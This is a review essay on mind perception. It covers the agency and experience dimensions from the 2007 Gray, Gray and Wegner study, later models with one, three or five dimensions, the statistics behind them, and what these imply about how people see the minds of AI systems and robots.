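# Agency and experience: how people perceive the minds of AI systems

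## Minds as people perceive them

Mind perception is the act of judging that an entity has mental capacities, such as thinking, remembering, planning, wanting or feeling pain. Psychologists and experimental philosophers study it by asking people what they think a baby, a dog, a company or a machine is capable of. Nobody observes another mind directly. When a man reaches for his pen, as Theriault and Young point out in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, an onlooker sees an arm and some fingers and infers that the man wants the pen, perhaps to write. Psychologists call inferring a particular wish or belief "theory of mind". Mind perception is the more general judgment of whether an entity has wishes or beliefs at all.

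People can perceive a mind in something whether or not it has one. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described a bully, a rescue and a furious triangle smashing up a room, though the shapes had no feelings. The same distinction between perception and fact applies to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat mind perception as the broad process and anthropomorphism as the attribution of specifically human-like properties. They treat whether an AI system's workings justify such attributions as a separate question that has to be answered one capacity at a time. A survey asking whether chatbots feel pain would be evidence about the respondents, whichever answer most of them gave.

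### Agency and experience

Much of the research sorts perceived capacities into two groups. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember, communicate and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, including hunger, pain, fear and pleasure. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed this division in 2007, based on a survey of more than 2,000 people.

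An infant is the clearest case of experience with little agency. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* reports that respondents in that survey thought a five-month-old had feelings but did not regard it as accountable for its actions. Parents act on the same view when they comfort a screaming baby rather than reproach it.

People attribute agency to corporations more readily than experience. They readily agree that a company intends to release a product or believes that its profits will rise, but they find it wrong, sometimes laughably so, to say that it is getting depressed, as Knobe (2011) reports in *Finding the Mind in the Body*.

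People see a chess program as more like a corporation than an infant. Anyone who plays against it has to consider whether it is going for the bishop or protecting its king, and so attributes goals to it. Yet Theriault and Young remark that a bored owner could take the chess computer apart and turn it into a toaster without a qualm.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be right or wrong and which others can hold responsible. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong and whose welfare counts, a status called moral patiency. A healthy adult is both, while an infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

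Blame plausibly goes with agency, and being wronged with experience. Blaming someone makes sense only if that person could foresee the result, tell right from wrong and hold back. In an interview with Harvard Gazette, Kurt Gray pointed to the insanity defence, in which courts assess what a defendant was able to understand and control. Wronging someone seems to require that things can go well or badly for the victim, and pain is the most obvious way for things to go badly. Theriault and Young illustrate both with a case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Once people declare a man insane, they stop holding him accountable, but his suffering still counts, and they would not excuse themselves for treating him badly.

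Pairing experience with moral standing and agency with responsibility is plausible but imperfect. People condemn the pollution of a landscape even though it feels nothing, and the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery have argued that perceived agency also contributes to moral standing. The link between agency and responsibility is also partly circular. Gray, Gray and Wegner count a capacity for morality among the agency capacities, so an entity that scores high on agency has already received some credit for knowing right from wrong. Gray and Wegner later proposed that people who see an entity in one moral role, either as the one who acts or as the one acted upon, see it less in the other. They named this hypothesis moral typecasting.

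### Experience, consciousness and sentience

In this literature, "experience" means a set of capacities that survey respondents rate, whereas philosophers usually mean phenomenal consciousness, the subjective side of mental life. As Thomas Nagel put it, there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. David Chalmers, whom Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff quote in *The genuine problem of consciousness*, gives the felt quality of redness as an example. *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines the concept with positive and negative examples. Sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams are phenomenally conscious, while the release of growth hormone, a standing intention and knowledge not currently in use are not.

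Phenomenal consciousness differs from what the psychologists call experience in at least two ways. Seeing red is as good an example of phenomenal consciousness as being in pain, but the psychologists' definition emphasizes the body and the emotions. Also, a respondent may give a robot the same low score for fear whether they mean that it has no inner life or only that it would not tremble and run away.

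Sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. A creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Perceived experience is closer to perceived sentience, because pain, fear and pleasure are all good or bad for whoever has them. This also makes perceived experience the more natural measure to compare with moral concern.

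### From a single scale to two stances

People don't think a chess program feels more than a frog does, even though it thinks better. This contradicts the older assumption that people place minds on a single scale, with a stone at the bottom, a frog and a dog higher up, and an adult human at the top. If they did, an infant would seem to have slightly less of every mental capacity than a child, and anything that thinks better than a frog would also seem to feel more.

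Knobe criticises a traditional theory that people judge whether something has a mind from its behaviour. According to this theory, people explain what a thing does by beliefs and desires they cannot see, much as a physicist explains observations by unseen particles. On this view, people credit a fish with a mind, but not a toaster, because the fish responds to its surroundings in complicated ways while the toaster only makes toast.

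Dennett's account of the intentional stance also emphasizes prediction. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People take the physical stance when they apply the laws of matter, for example to predict what will happen when one billiard ball rolls toward another. They take the design stance when they rely on what a thing is for, as when the owner of an alarm clock expects it to ring at the set hour without needing to know how it works. They take the intentional stance when they treat a thing as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever best serves its goals, given what it believes. A novice playing against a chess computer can't use its physics or understand its program, so he has to play as if it wanted to win. This strategy is useful whether or not the computer can actually think.

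The stance can also mislead. Theriault and Young give the example of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Kasparov had earlier beaten the machine from the design stance. Because he knew that it drew its openings from an archive of past games, he played moves that the archive rarely contained. Late in the first game of 1997, Deep Blue failed to select a move and, because of a bug, made a random one that gave up a rook for no visible reason. Kasparov apparently looked for a purpose behind the move, and he later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster play for the machine.

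Philosophers disagree about whether having beliefs and goals is separate from being perceived to have them. Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views. For a realist, whether someone holds a belief is like whether he has a virus, an internal fact about which observers can only make good guesses. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether he has style. An interpretationist has less reason to ask what a chess program "really" wants once attributing goals to it has proved useful. The contrast is harder to apply to pain, because most people suppose that there is a fact about whether something hurts.

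The intentional stance leaves out moral concern, as the toaster example suggested. In 2006 the philosopher Philip Robbins and the neuroscientist Anthony Jack proposed another stance, the phenomenal stance, in which people regard something as a conscious, feeling being. According to Jack and colleagues, the intentional stance helps people to compete and cooperate, while the phenomenal stance supports social bonding and moral thinking. They also observe that people switch easily between regarding a computer as a mechanism and saying that it is "trying to print", but find it much harder to regard the same object as both a mechanism and something that feels.

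Robbins and Jack based part of their argument on the difference between cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's state of mind, and emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On their reading, psychopathy impairs emotional empathy but spares cognitive empathy, and autism does the reverse, which would suggest that the two stances rest on separate abilities. The autism half of the argument is weak. Theriault and Young note that some autistic people have difficulty identifying basic emotions in faces, and that individuals vary too much to fit so sharp a contrast.

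### Thoughts without feelings

In studies published in 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested the division on ordinary speakers. They chose a corporation because it has goals, takes in information and makes plans, but has no biological body. In one study, participants read ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). According to the averages in Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, sentences about believing, intending, wanting, knowing and deciding scored between 5.2 and 6.6, and sentences about feelings and experiences between 2.1 and 4.7. A further study tested the effect of the word "feeling". Saying that Acme "regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while saying that it "is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Similarly, being upset scored 5.3 and feeling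 upset 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have an everyday concept of phenomenal consciousness and withhold it from companies. However, the versions without "feeling" also mentioned something to be upset or regretful about, which may have helped them sound natural.

Sytsma and Machery had 51 students in Pittsburgh rate the original ten sentences and found much the same split. They then gave another 22 students a list about things a company can or cannot do, with nothing about minds.

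| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Kind | Mean rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | thought | 6.5 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | thought | 5.8 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | feeling | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | feeling | 2.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | feeling | 1.6 |
| is suing GenCorp | company behaviour | 6.2 |
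| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | individual behaviour | 1.2 |

Ratings of sentences about Acme suing and eating differ about as much as ratings of sentences about its thoughts and feelings. Perhaps joy sounds wrong for Acme because Acme cannot smile or laugh, in which case the ratings would not be evidence about a concept of consciousness. Sytsma and Machery argue that a fair test has to compare entities that behave and function alike.

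Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, criticize the same experiments on different grounds. They present evidence that people who accept a sentence about what a company thinks are generally thinking of its members, and so are not attributing a mind to the company itself. In a brain-imaging study that Knobe ran with Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe, sentences about corporate intentions activated the regions that people use to think about other minds, particularly the right temporoparietal junction. Knobe takes this as a sign that such talk is more than metaphor, but readers who were thinking about the employees would presumably show the same activation.

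The philosopher Bryce Huebner asked participants to imagine a robot that behaves exactly like a human being on every psychological test. According to Joshua Knobe, they were willing to say that the robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. Since the robot behaved just like a person, Knobe infers that participants were unwilling to attribute feelings to it because it lacked a biological body. He suggests that people use one process to understand beliefs and goals, which works something like a scientific theory, and a separate process to understand feelings, which depends on awareness of the body.

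The first half of that proposal has better support than the second. Knobe and Prinz had themselves described a chair that a sorceress endows with a mind, so that it plans, makes requests and complains when nobody carries them out. Asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme, even though the chair has no flesh either. In *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, a 2008 article in Scientific American, Knobe conceded that nobody yet had a theory to explain the whole pattern of answers.

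Wyrwa (2025) also criticizes the phenomenal stance directly in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*. He argues that lay people probably have no concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that defenders of the stance often conflate conscious states with emotional ones. He reports experiments in which attributing certain conscious states lowered perceived moral patiency. In his view, people's moral concern follows the emotions and moods they attribute. If he is right, this is a bigger problem for the philosophical theory than for the psychologists' measure, which already consists largely of capacities such as fear and pleasure.

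In this early work, people see AI much as they see corporations, as having some agency and little experience. If responsibility depends on perceived agency and moral concern on perceived experience, people could blame an AI system for the harm it does, or trust it with decisions because it seems to reason well, and still think that nothing anyone does to it could wrong it. Freire and colleagues stress that granting a system competence does not commit anyone to granting it feelings or welfare, so these views are consistent, but they may still be mistaken. People who deny feeling to a system that has it will overlook suffering, and people who see a responsible agent where there is none may fail to hold the company that built it responsible.

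## How the 2007 study found two dimensions

Knobe and Prinz started from a distinction between thoughts and feelings and wrote sentences to test it. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) instead took a list of 18 mental capacities and used statistics to see how many groups they formed. The two dimensions in their one-page *Science* article, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, have shaped much of the later research on how people see other minds, including those of machines.

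### From comparisons to a table of averages

Visitors to the survey website saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a girl of five, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. Three were animals: a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee. The others were a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot. The descriptions appear in Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Kismet's description includes its ability to pick up social signals and respond with its gaze, face, posture and babbling, but nothing about planning or memory.

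Each visitor then chose a survey. Eighteen surveys each covered one capacity, such as pain, and six each covered a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of the 13 characters on that capacity or judgment, using a five-point scale from "much more" one character, through "both equally", to "much more" the other. In the pain survey, for example, they judged whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain.

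Visitors started about 3,400 surveys, and 2,040 people completed 2,399 of them, or about 100 for each capacity or judgment. Most respondents had found the site through links from psychology pages. Their average age was 30, 64% were women, 78% were white and 70% were Christian.

For each survey, Gray and colleagues averaged each character's ratings over its 12 comparisons and all respondents, which produced a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities, or 234 averages. Each average is fairly precise because it combines so many ratings, but averaging removes any disagreement between respondents. The scores are also only relative. Respondents thought the character with the lowest pain score was less capable of pain than the other twelve, but they may have thought it felt some pain or none.

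### Principal component analysis

If the characters with high scores for fear also have high scores for hunger, those two columns of the table are strongly correlated. Eighteen columns give 153 correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Principal component analysis summarises them with a few underlying dimensions.

The method first rescales each capacity so that its variance, which measures how much the characters differ on it, is 1. The total variance then equals the number of variables, as in the worked example in UCLA's *factor analysis*, so here it is 18. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the capacities that captures the most of this total variance. The second captures as much as possible of what remains and is uncorrelated with the first.

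A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. A component with an eigenvalue of 1 captures only as much variance as a single capacity, so researchers often keep only those above 1. Gray and colleagues found two such components, with eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46. They captured 88% and 8% of the variance (each eigenvalue divided by 18, the number of capacities).

A loading is the correlation between one capacity and one component. Its square is the share of that capacity's variance that the component explains. The squared loadings of all 18 capacities on a component add up to that component's eigenvalue.

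### Rotation

The initial components are often hard to interpret because the method picks them to capture variance, not to separate kinds of capacity, so researchers usually rotate them. Each capacity can be plotted as a point, with its loading on the first component along one axis and its loading on the second along the other. Rotation turns the axes while the points stay fixed, as the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Exploratory Factor Analysis* explains. Gray and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles and turns them so that, as far as possible, each capacity loads heavily on one and lightly on the other.

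The researchers named the two rotated axes Experience and Agency. The first two columns of figures below are the loadings they published. The last column approximates each capacity's loading on the first component before rotation, and was calculated from the published loadings by turning the axes back by 45 degrees.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency | First component before rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
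| Hunger | .97 | .15 | .79 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | .88 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | .92 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 | .96 |
| Rage | .78 | .58 | .96 |
| Desire | .76 | .64 | .99 |
| Personality | .72 | .68 | .99 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 | .99 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 | .99 |
| Embarrassment | .70 | .65 | .95 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 | .90 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | .81 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 | .91 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 | .88 |
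| Emotion recognition | .54 | .83 | .97 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 | .97 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 | .99 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 | 1.00 |

Hunger, fear and pain define experience, and self-control, morality and memory define agency. Seven capacities load almost equally on both dimensions, with the two loadings within .08 of each other: personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy, communication and thought. Gray and colleagues assigned every capacity to the dimension on which it loaded more heavily, so consciousness went to experience by a margin of .02. Their survey described consciousness as "having experiences and being aware of things", which covers both feeling and noticing, and respondents could reasonably have had either in mind.

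Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, points to these middling capacities. He also finds the agency dimension an odd mixture, since memory, morality and recognising emotions are less obviously forms of agency than planning or self-control.

### What the 88% measures

Gray and colleagues attributed 88% of the variance to experience and 8% to agency. These shares make experience look eleven times as important, but they are from before rotation, whereas the published loadings are from after it. Squaring and adding the published loadings gives 8.73 for experience and 8.57 for agency. Divided by 18, these are 48.5% and 47.6% of the variance. The total is about 17.3 both before and after rotation, so rotation only changed how it was divided between the two dimensions. This is common with varimax, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Factor Rotation* gives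 an example.

The 88% therefore belongs to a component best described as "more mind", rather than to experience or agency. Characters that respondents ranked high on one capacity tended to rank high on nearly all of them. Every capacity loads on this component at .79 or above, with thought highest and hunger lowest. The loadings imply, for example, that scores for pain (an experience capacity) and planning (an agency capacity) correlated at about .83 across the 13 characters. Even hunger and self-control, the two capacities furthest apart, correlated at about .3.

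The component that explains 8% of the variance contrasts the two groups. Hunger loads on it at about .58, self-control at about −.56, and consciousness close to zero. A character scores high on this component if people think it has more hunger and fear than its general level of mind would suggest, and low if they think it has more self-control and memory than that level would suggest.

The same data can be described equally well as one large general component and a small contrast, or as two dimensions of equal size. Researchers rotate the components because the result is easier to interpret. Gray and colleagues acknowledged that people often use the two dimensions together, and suggested that this could explain why earlier writers had imagined a single scale. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022), Tzelios, Williams and colleagues found a single component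 that explained 80% to 85% of the variance in ratings of about 40 entities, though they asked about far fewer capacities than Gray and colleagues had.

A small contrast can still be important, because a single scale might place God and an infant close together even though people expect very different things from them.

### God, the infant and Kismet

Gray and colleagues used the rotated components to give each character a score for experience and one for agency, and plotted the scores as a map. Ordinary adults are at the top of both dimensions. The infant is high on experience and low on agency, and God is the reverse. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) describes Kismet as very low on experience and middling on agency. The man in the vegetative state has some experience and very little agency, according to the caption in Macmillan's *Dimensions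 of Mind Perception*.

The map's axes run from 0 to 1 because Gray and colleagues rescaled the scores to make them easier to read. A score of 0 is the bottom of that range and does not mean that respondents saw no mind.

The choice of characters probably affected the result. A fetus, a girl and an adult differ mostly in how much mind people see in them, so they contribute to the general component. Without characters such as God and the infant, which have a lot of one dimension and little of the other, the analysis might well have produced only that component.

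Gray and colleagues also compared scores from different groups of respondents. People with stronger religious beliefs saw more agency in God and less in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman. Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. These comparisons need some caution, because 23 of 234 were statistically significant, and about 12 would be expected to reach significance by chance at the usual 5% level.

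### Punishment and harm

The moral findings come from the six surveys of personal judgments. One asked which of two characters deserved more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Another asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm if they had to harm one. Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character as before, and correlated the averages with the experience and agency scores.

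| Judgment | Correlation with agency (95% interval) | Correlation with experience (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | .82 (.49 to .94) | .22 (−.38 to .69) |
| Painful to harm | .26 (−.34 to .71) | .85 (.56 to .95) |

Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to moral responsibility, and experience to rights and privileges. The other four judgments correlated with both dimensions, at between .38 and .72. These judgments were about liking a character, saving it from destruction, making it happy and believing it has a soul.

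The original article does not include the intervals in the table. They are wide because each correlation is based on 13 characters, no matter how many people took the surveys. The standard method, developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.157 for r = .82. The standard error depends only on the number of characters and is 1/√(13 − 3), or .316. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of .537 to 1.777, which converts back to correlations of .49 to .94.

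The data support a positive link between agency and punishment, but it could be moderate or very strong. The link between experience and punishment could be substantial or absent. A thousand more respondents would hardly have narrowed these intervals, since that requires more characters. The intervals may even be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the characters are a random sample. Gray and colleagues picked them by hand, and three of the 13 (the man, the woman and the respondent) are ordinary people whom respondents rated much alike.

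The claim that the two dimensions have different moral roles depends on the gap between the correlations in each row. Gray and colleagues reported that both gaps were significant, with z values of 2.86 for punishment and 2.10 for harm (the threshold is 1.96). The two gaps are almost the same size, so the z values should be too. A standard test for correlations that share a variable reproduces the 2.10 for harm but gives only about 1.97 for punishment. The published 2.86 may be an error, and the evidence on punishment is weaker than it appears.

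With the axes turned back, the general component correlates at about .73 with deserving punishment and about .79 with being painful to harm. A single scale of "more mind" would therefore have predicted both judgments fairly well, but it could not have explained why they differ. Explaining that requires the smaller contrast, which correlates at about .4 with each judgment but in opposite directions.

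The wording of the questions also limits the conclusions. Respondents said how painful it would be for them to harm a character, which may partly reflect affection for dogs and little girls and is not the same as granting a character rights. Morality loads on agency at .93, so the link between agency and punishment is partly built in. A strength of the design is that largely separate groups of people answered the surveys, so the correlations can't be explained by respondents trying to keep their moral judgments consistent with their own ratings of pain or planning.

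Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, also argued that the main analysis would not be expected to find much more than one dimension, because the 2007 table had only 13 characters (the observations) for 18 capacities (the variables). Guidelines for this kind of statistics recommend many more observations than variables. This leaves open the possibility that there are more than two dimensions.

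### Replications

Other researchers have also found two dimensions, using several methods. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (2019), Willard and McNamara found two in how 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students perceived human minds and God's, but they found three in Fiji. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) also supports two dimensions, based on ratings by 181 people.

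In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (2016), Takahashi, Ban and Asada had 500 people in Japan rate seven targets on the same 18 capacities. They kept two components, which explained 63% and 12% of the variance, and called them experience and agency. But they published unrotated loadings, and all 18 capacities, including planning and thought, load at .62 or more on "experience". The two components are better read as another general component and a contrast between planning and hunger. This may also explain why robots and supercomputers scored higher on "agency" than adult humans, because low ratings for hunger and fear raise a target's score on an unrotated contrast. Takahashi and colleagues suggested a cultural explanation instead.

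Weisman and colleagues ran the closest replication, using the original characters and capacities with 248 American adults. After rotation, agency accounted for 42% of the variance and experience for 39%. They contrasted this even split with the original study's 88% and 8%, but those were the figures before rotation. The original split was just as even after rotation, so the two studies agree better than Weisman and colleagues thought. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from experience to agency, mostly by small margins.

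They then repeated the procedure with 40 capacities and 549 people, and again found two dimensions close to agency and experience. Consciousness was still hard to place, because it leaned towards experience in the direct replication (.68 against .51) and towards agency in the longer version (.61 against .42). Weisman and colleagues accept that the two dimensions reliably describe how people compare different beings, but they doubt that comparing beings can reveal how people divide up mental life.

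## Whether two dimensions are enough

The 2007 study had people compare thirteen characters on one capacity at a time. Weisman and colleagues instead had people rate one or two beings on forty capacities, and found three groups of capacities rather than two. Other researchers, using other lists and other beings, have found one, two, three or five groups. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers collected and analysed the ratings.

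### Body, heart and mind

In the first of four studies that Weisman and colleagues published in 2017, 405 American adults each rated either a beetle or a robot on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what they can do. Nearly everyone would give an adult human the highest rating on everything, and ratings that don't vary can't correlate. The second study repeated the first with 406 new participants. In the third, 400 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

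The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that models only the variation the capacities share. All four studies produced three factors, which they named body, heart and mind. Hunger, pain, tiredness and fear define body. Embarrassment, pride, guilt, self-restraint and telling right from wrong define heart. Mind consists of remembering, recognising someone, seeing, hearing and working toward a goal. Experience was no longer a single group, since pain belonged to body and pride to heart. The seven agency capacities of 2007 no longer formed a single group either, as their loadings in the first study show.

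| Agency capacity in 2007 | Closest item in 2017 | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | understanding how others are feeling | .06 | .72 | .28 |
| Morality | telling right from wrong | −.04 | .62 | .31 |
| Self-control | exercising self-restraint | .24 | .57 | .30 |
| Thought | having thoughts | .51 | .55 | .21 |
| Memory | remembering things | −.20 | .18 | .71 |
| Communication | communicating with others | −.03 | .21 | .64 |
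| Planning | working toward a goal | .09 | .17 | .62 |

Unexpectedly, having free will loaded on body (.71) and holding beliefs loaded on heart (.77). Weisman and colleagues suspect that ordinary speakers understand these phrases differently from academics, taking free will to mean something like moving without a push from outside, and beliefs to mean moral or personal convictions. If so, a respondent who says that a robot holds no beliefs may mean only that it has no convictions, and would still agree that it stores information.

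When Weisman and colleagues used the longer list of capacities in the 2007 procedure, they still got two dimensions. The third factor must therefore come from what they asked each person to do in their own studies and how they analysed the answers, not from the longer list.

### Two questions about the same ratings

A small example with invented numbers shows how both results can be right. The first four rows below are average ratings of four characters, and the last four are the individual ratings behind the robot's average.

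| Constructed ratings, 0 to 6 | Pain | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, average | 1 | 1 |
| Frog, average | 3 | 2 |
| Dog, average | 5 | 4 |
| Adult human, average | 6 | 6 |
| Robot, rated by Ann | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, rated by Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Robot, rated by Carla | 2 | 0 |
| Robot, rated by Dev | 2 | 2 |

The average ratings of pain and joy correlate at .97 across the four characters, so an analysis of the averages would merge them into one dimension. Among the four people who judged the robot, the two ratings correlate at exactly zero, so an analysis of those ratings would separate them. The averages show whether beings that seem more capable of pain also seem more capable of joy, while the individual ratings show whether a person who grants a robot pain also grants it joy. Someone can believe that pain and joy go together in nature and still think an engineer could build a robot with only one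 of them.

The published loadings show a milder version of this in real data. Multiplying two capacities' loadings on each dimension and adding the products gives the correlation the dimensions imply between them. For pain and pride, the implied correlation is about .91 across the 2007 characters and about .34 in the first study of beetles and robots.

However, Weisman and colleagues' correlations also mix disagreement between people with differences between a beetle and a robot, because they put the ratings of both into one table. The clearest sign is "doing computations", which loaded at −.73 on body in each of the first two studies and at −.79 in the third. Participants who attributed more hunger and pain thus tended to attribute less computing. Since few people are likely to believe that hunger prevents computing, the pattern probably arose because those who rated a beetle gave it hunger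 and little computing, and those who rated a robot did the reverse. With 21 entities, including human adults, who both feel hunger and compute, the loading on body shrank to −.40, and computing loaded most heavily on heart (.51).

Weisman and colleagues had planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately. They came to regard the plan as flawed because a separate analysis can only find dimensions on which people disagree about that one being, and would miss the differences between beings. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result was a split between emotional and perceptual capacities, which supports the division between heart and mind. The evidence for a separate body factor depends more on analysing an animal and a machine together.

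### Deciding how many components to keep

A principal component analysis of 28 capacities produces 28 components, and the researcher has to decide which of them mean anything. The common rule of keeping components with eigenvalues above 1 keeps too many. If the 28 capacities were unrelated, every eigenvalue in the whole population would be exactly 1. But in a sample of 148 people, some capacities would correlate by chance, so the largest component would have an eigenvalue of about 2, and a dozen or so would exceed 1.

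Parallel analysis estimates how large eigenvalues can be by chance. The researcher shuffles each column of the table separately, so that one person's rating of pain is beside someone else's rating of joy. Each capacity keeps the same set of ratings, but the real correlations between capacities disappear. The researcher then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table and repeats the procedure hundreds of times. The researcher keeps a component from the original table only if its eigenvalue is at least as large as the one in the same position in the shuffled tables.

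Malle used this test in a series of studies in 2019. In the first, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a rabbit, a robot and a city council, on 28 capacities. The usual rule gave four components, the last with an eigenvalue of 1.04, and parallel analysis gave three. Malle named these three affect (hunger, pain, anger and joy), moral and mental regulation (shame, values, obligations, deliberating and choosing) and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating). In a second study, with 54 capacities and 415 people, parallel analysis again gave three components, and the usual rule gave five.

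Malle's three dimensions resemble body, heart and mind, with some differences over the emotions. Malle's affect dimension includes joy, and in the second study also love and gratitude, while Weisman and colleagues assign joy and love mainly to heart. Malle doubts that "heart" is a good name for a factor that includes self-restraint and having thoughts. But both models divide agency in much the same way, with moral judgment and self-control in one part and perception, memory and communication in the other. The two parts are related. When Malle used a rotation that allows dimensions to correlate, the correlations were between about .3 and .5. People who attribute one part to an entity tend to attribute the other, so a combined agency score still provides some information.

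The five-part variant has weaker support. It comes from 159 people who said which capacities they would like a home robot or a military robot to have. In this version, affect splits into negative feelings and positive, social ones, and the moral dimension splits into moral cognition and social cognition. The first split is easy to understand, since a buyer might want a robot to be grateful without wanting it to feel pain. But parallel analysis had again recommended three components, and Malle extracted five because the three were impossible to interpret. That was reasonable to try, but it is a poor basis for claiming that people divide the mind into five.

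Malle reports that Kozak, Marsh and Wegner analysed ten items in 2006 and found three dimensions: emotion (feelings, pain, pleasure), intention (planning, goals, doing things on purpose) and cognition (consciousness, memory, thought). Wegner published the two-dimensional model a year later. The 2006 analysis had only three or four items for each dimension, so small changes to the list could easily have altered the result.

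Tzelios and colleagues, however, conclude that one dimension is enough. Their participants, undergraduates in samples of 37 to 156, each rated all 40 or 43 entities. The researchers applied nine tests for the number of components, including a shuffling test much like parallel analysis, and nearly all pointed to one. The design has strengths, particularly the range of entities and the lack of any effect of question order. But the researchers averaged the ratings across participants before the analysis, as Gray and colleagues had done, and asked about only six to nine capacities.

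With so few capacities, a second component was very unlikely to emerge. In one of the studies with six capacities, the first component explained 83% of the variance. The eigenvalues of the other five totaled about 1, so none of them could reasonably have passed the usual cutoff of 1, let alone parallel analysis. Tzelios and colleagues themselves say that more capacities might change the structure.

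The same difficulty affects the 2007 data. A shuffled table of 13 characters and 18 capacities would have a second eigenvalue of about 3, while Gray and colleagues observed 1.46, so parallel analysis would not support retaining their second dimension. But the first component accounted for 15.85 of the 18 units of variance, leaving only 2.15, so no second component could have reached 3. Parallel analysis is useful for identifying chance components among others of similar size, but it works poorly for a small dimension beside a very large one. Replication is better evidence in that case, and the contrast between agency and experience has replicated.

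A large general component appears even in the studies that support three factors. Weisman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the first unrotated factor accounted for 46% of the variance when people rated beetles and robots, and for 63% when they rated the 21 entities. A single scale seems to explain more when the beings differ more in how much mind people see in them overall. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, a study from Japan, ratings of a club and a company suggested two factors, while ratings of their members suggested three. Probably no single number of factors holds for every kind of target.

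The number of dimensions also varies by population. Tzelios and colleagues note that in later work across five cultures, the three-part solution of body, heart and mind held in the United States but fitted less well elsewhere. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from American adults.

### What an agency score hides about machines

Tzelios and colleagues' single scale places Siri, Apple's voice assistant, between a fertilised human egg and a virus, and Google below a tree. The students are very unlikely to have thought that Siri and a virus have similar abilities. The scale averages memory with hunger, pain and morality, and so hides that a voice assistant plausibly has memory but not the other three.

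Two dimensions are an improvement, but the usual summary of robots as very low on experience and middling on agency still leaves out much of what people say about them. Participants in the 2017 studies readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which count as experience in the ordinary sense. They largely denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which sound like agency. The 2007 list contained no perceptual capacities. When Weisman and colleagues added some and used the 2007 method, seeing and perceiving depth fell on the agency side, along with self-restraint and moral judgment. A middling agency score could therefore describe a robot that people consider average in every agency capacity, or one they think sees and remembers very well but cannot tell right from wrong.

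The difference matters for responsibility. If a study finds that perceived agency predicts blame for a machine, a combined score cannot show whether people are responding to the machine's memory or to its grasp of right and wrong. Weisman and colleagues make a similar point about moral judgment in general, noting that an observer may want to know whether the culprit feels remorse, which is an experience, or whether the victim provoked the attack, which is an exercise of agency.

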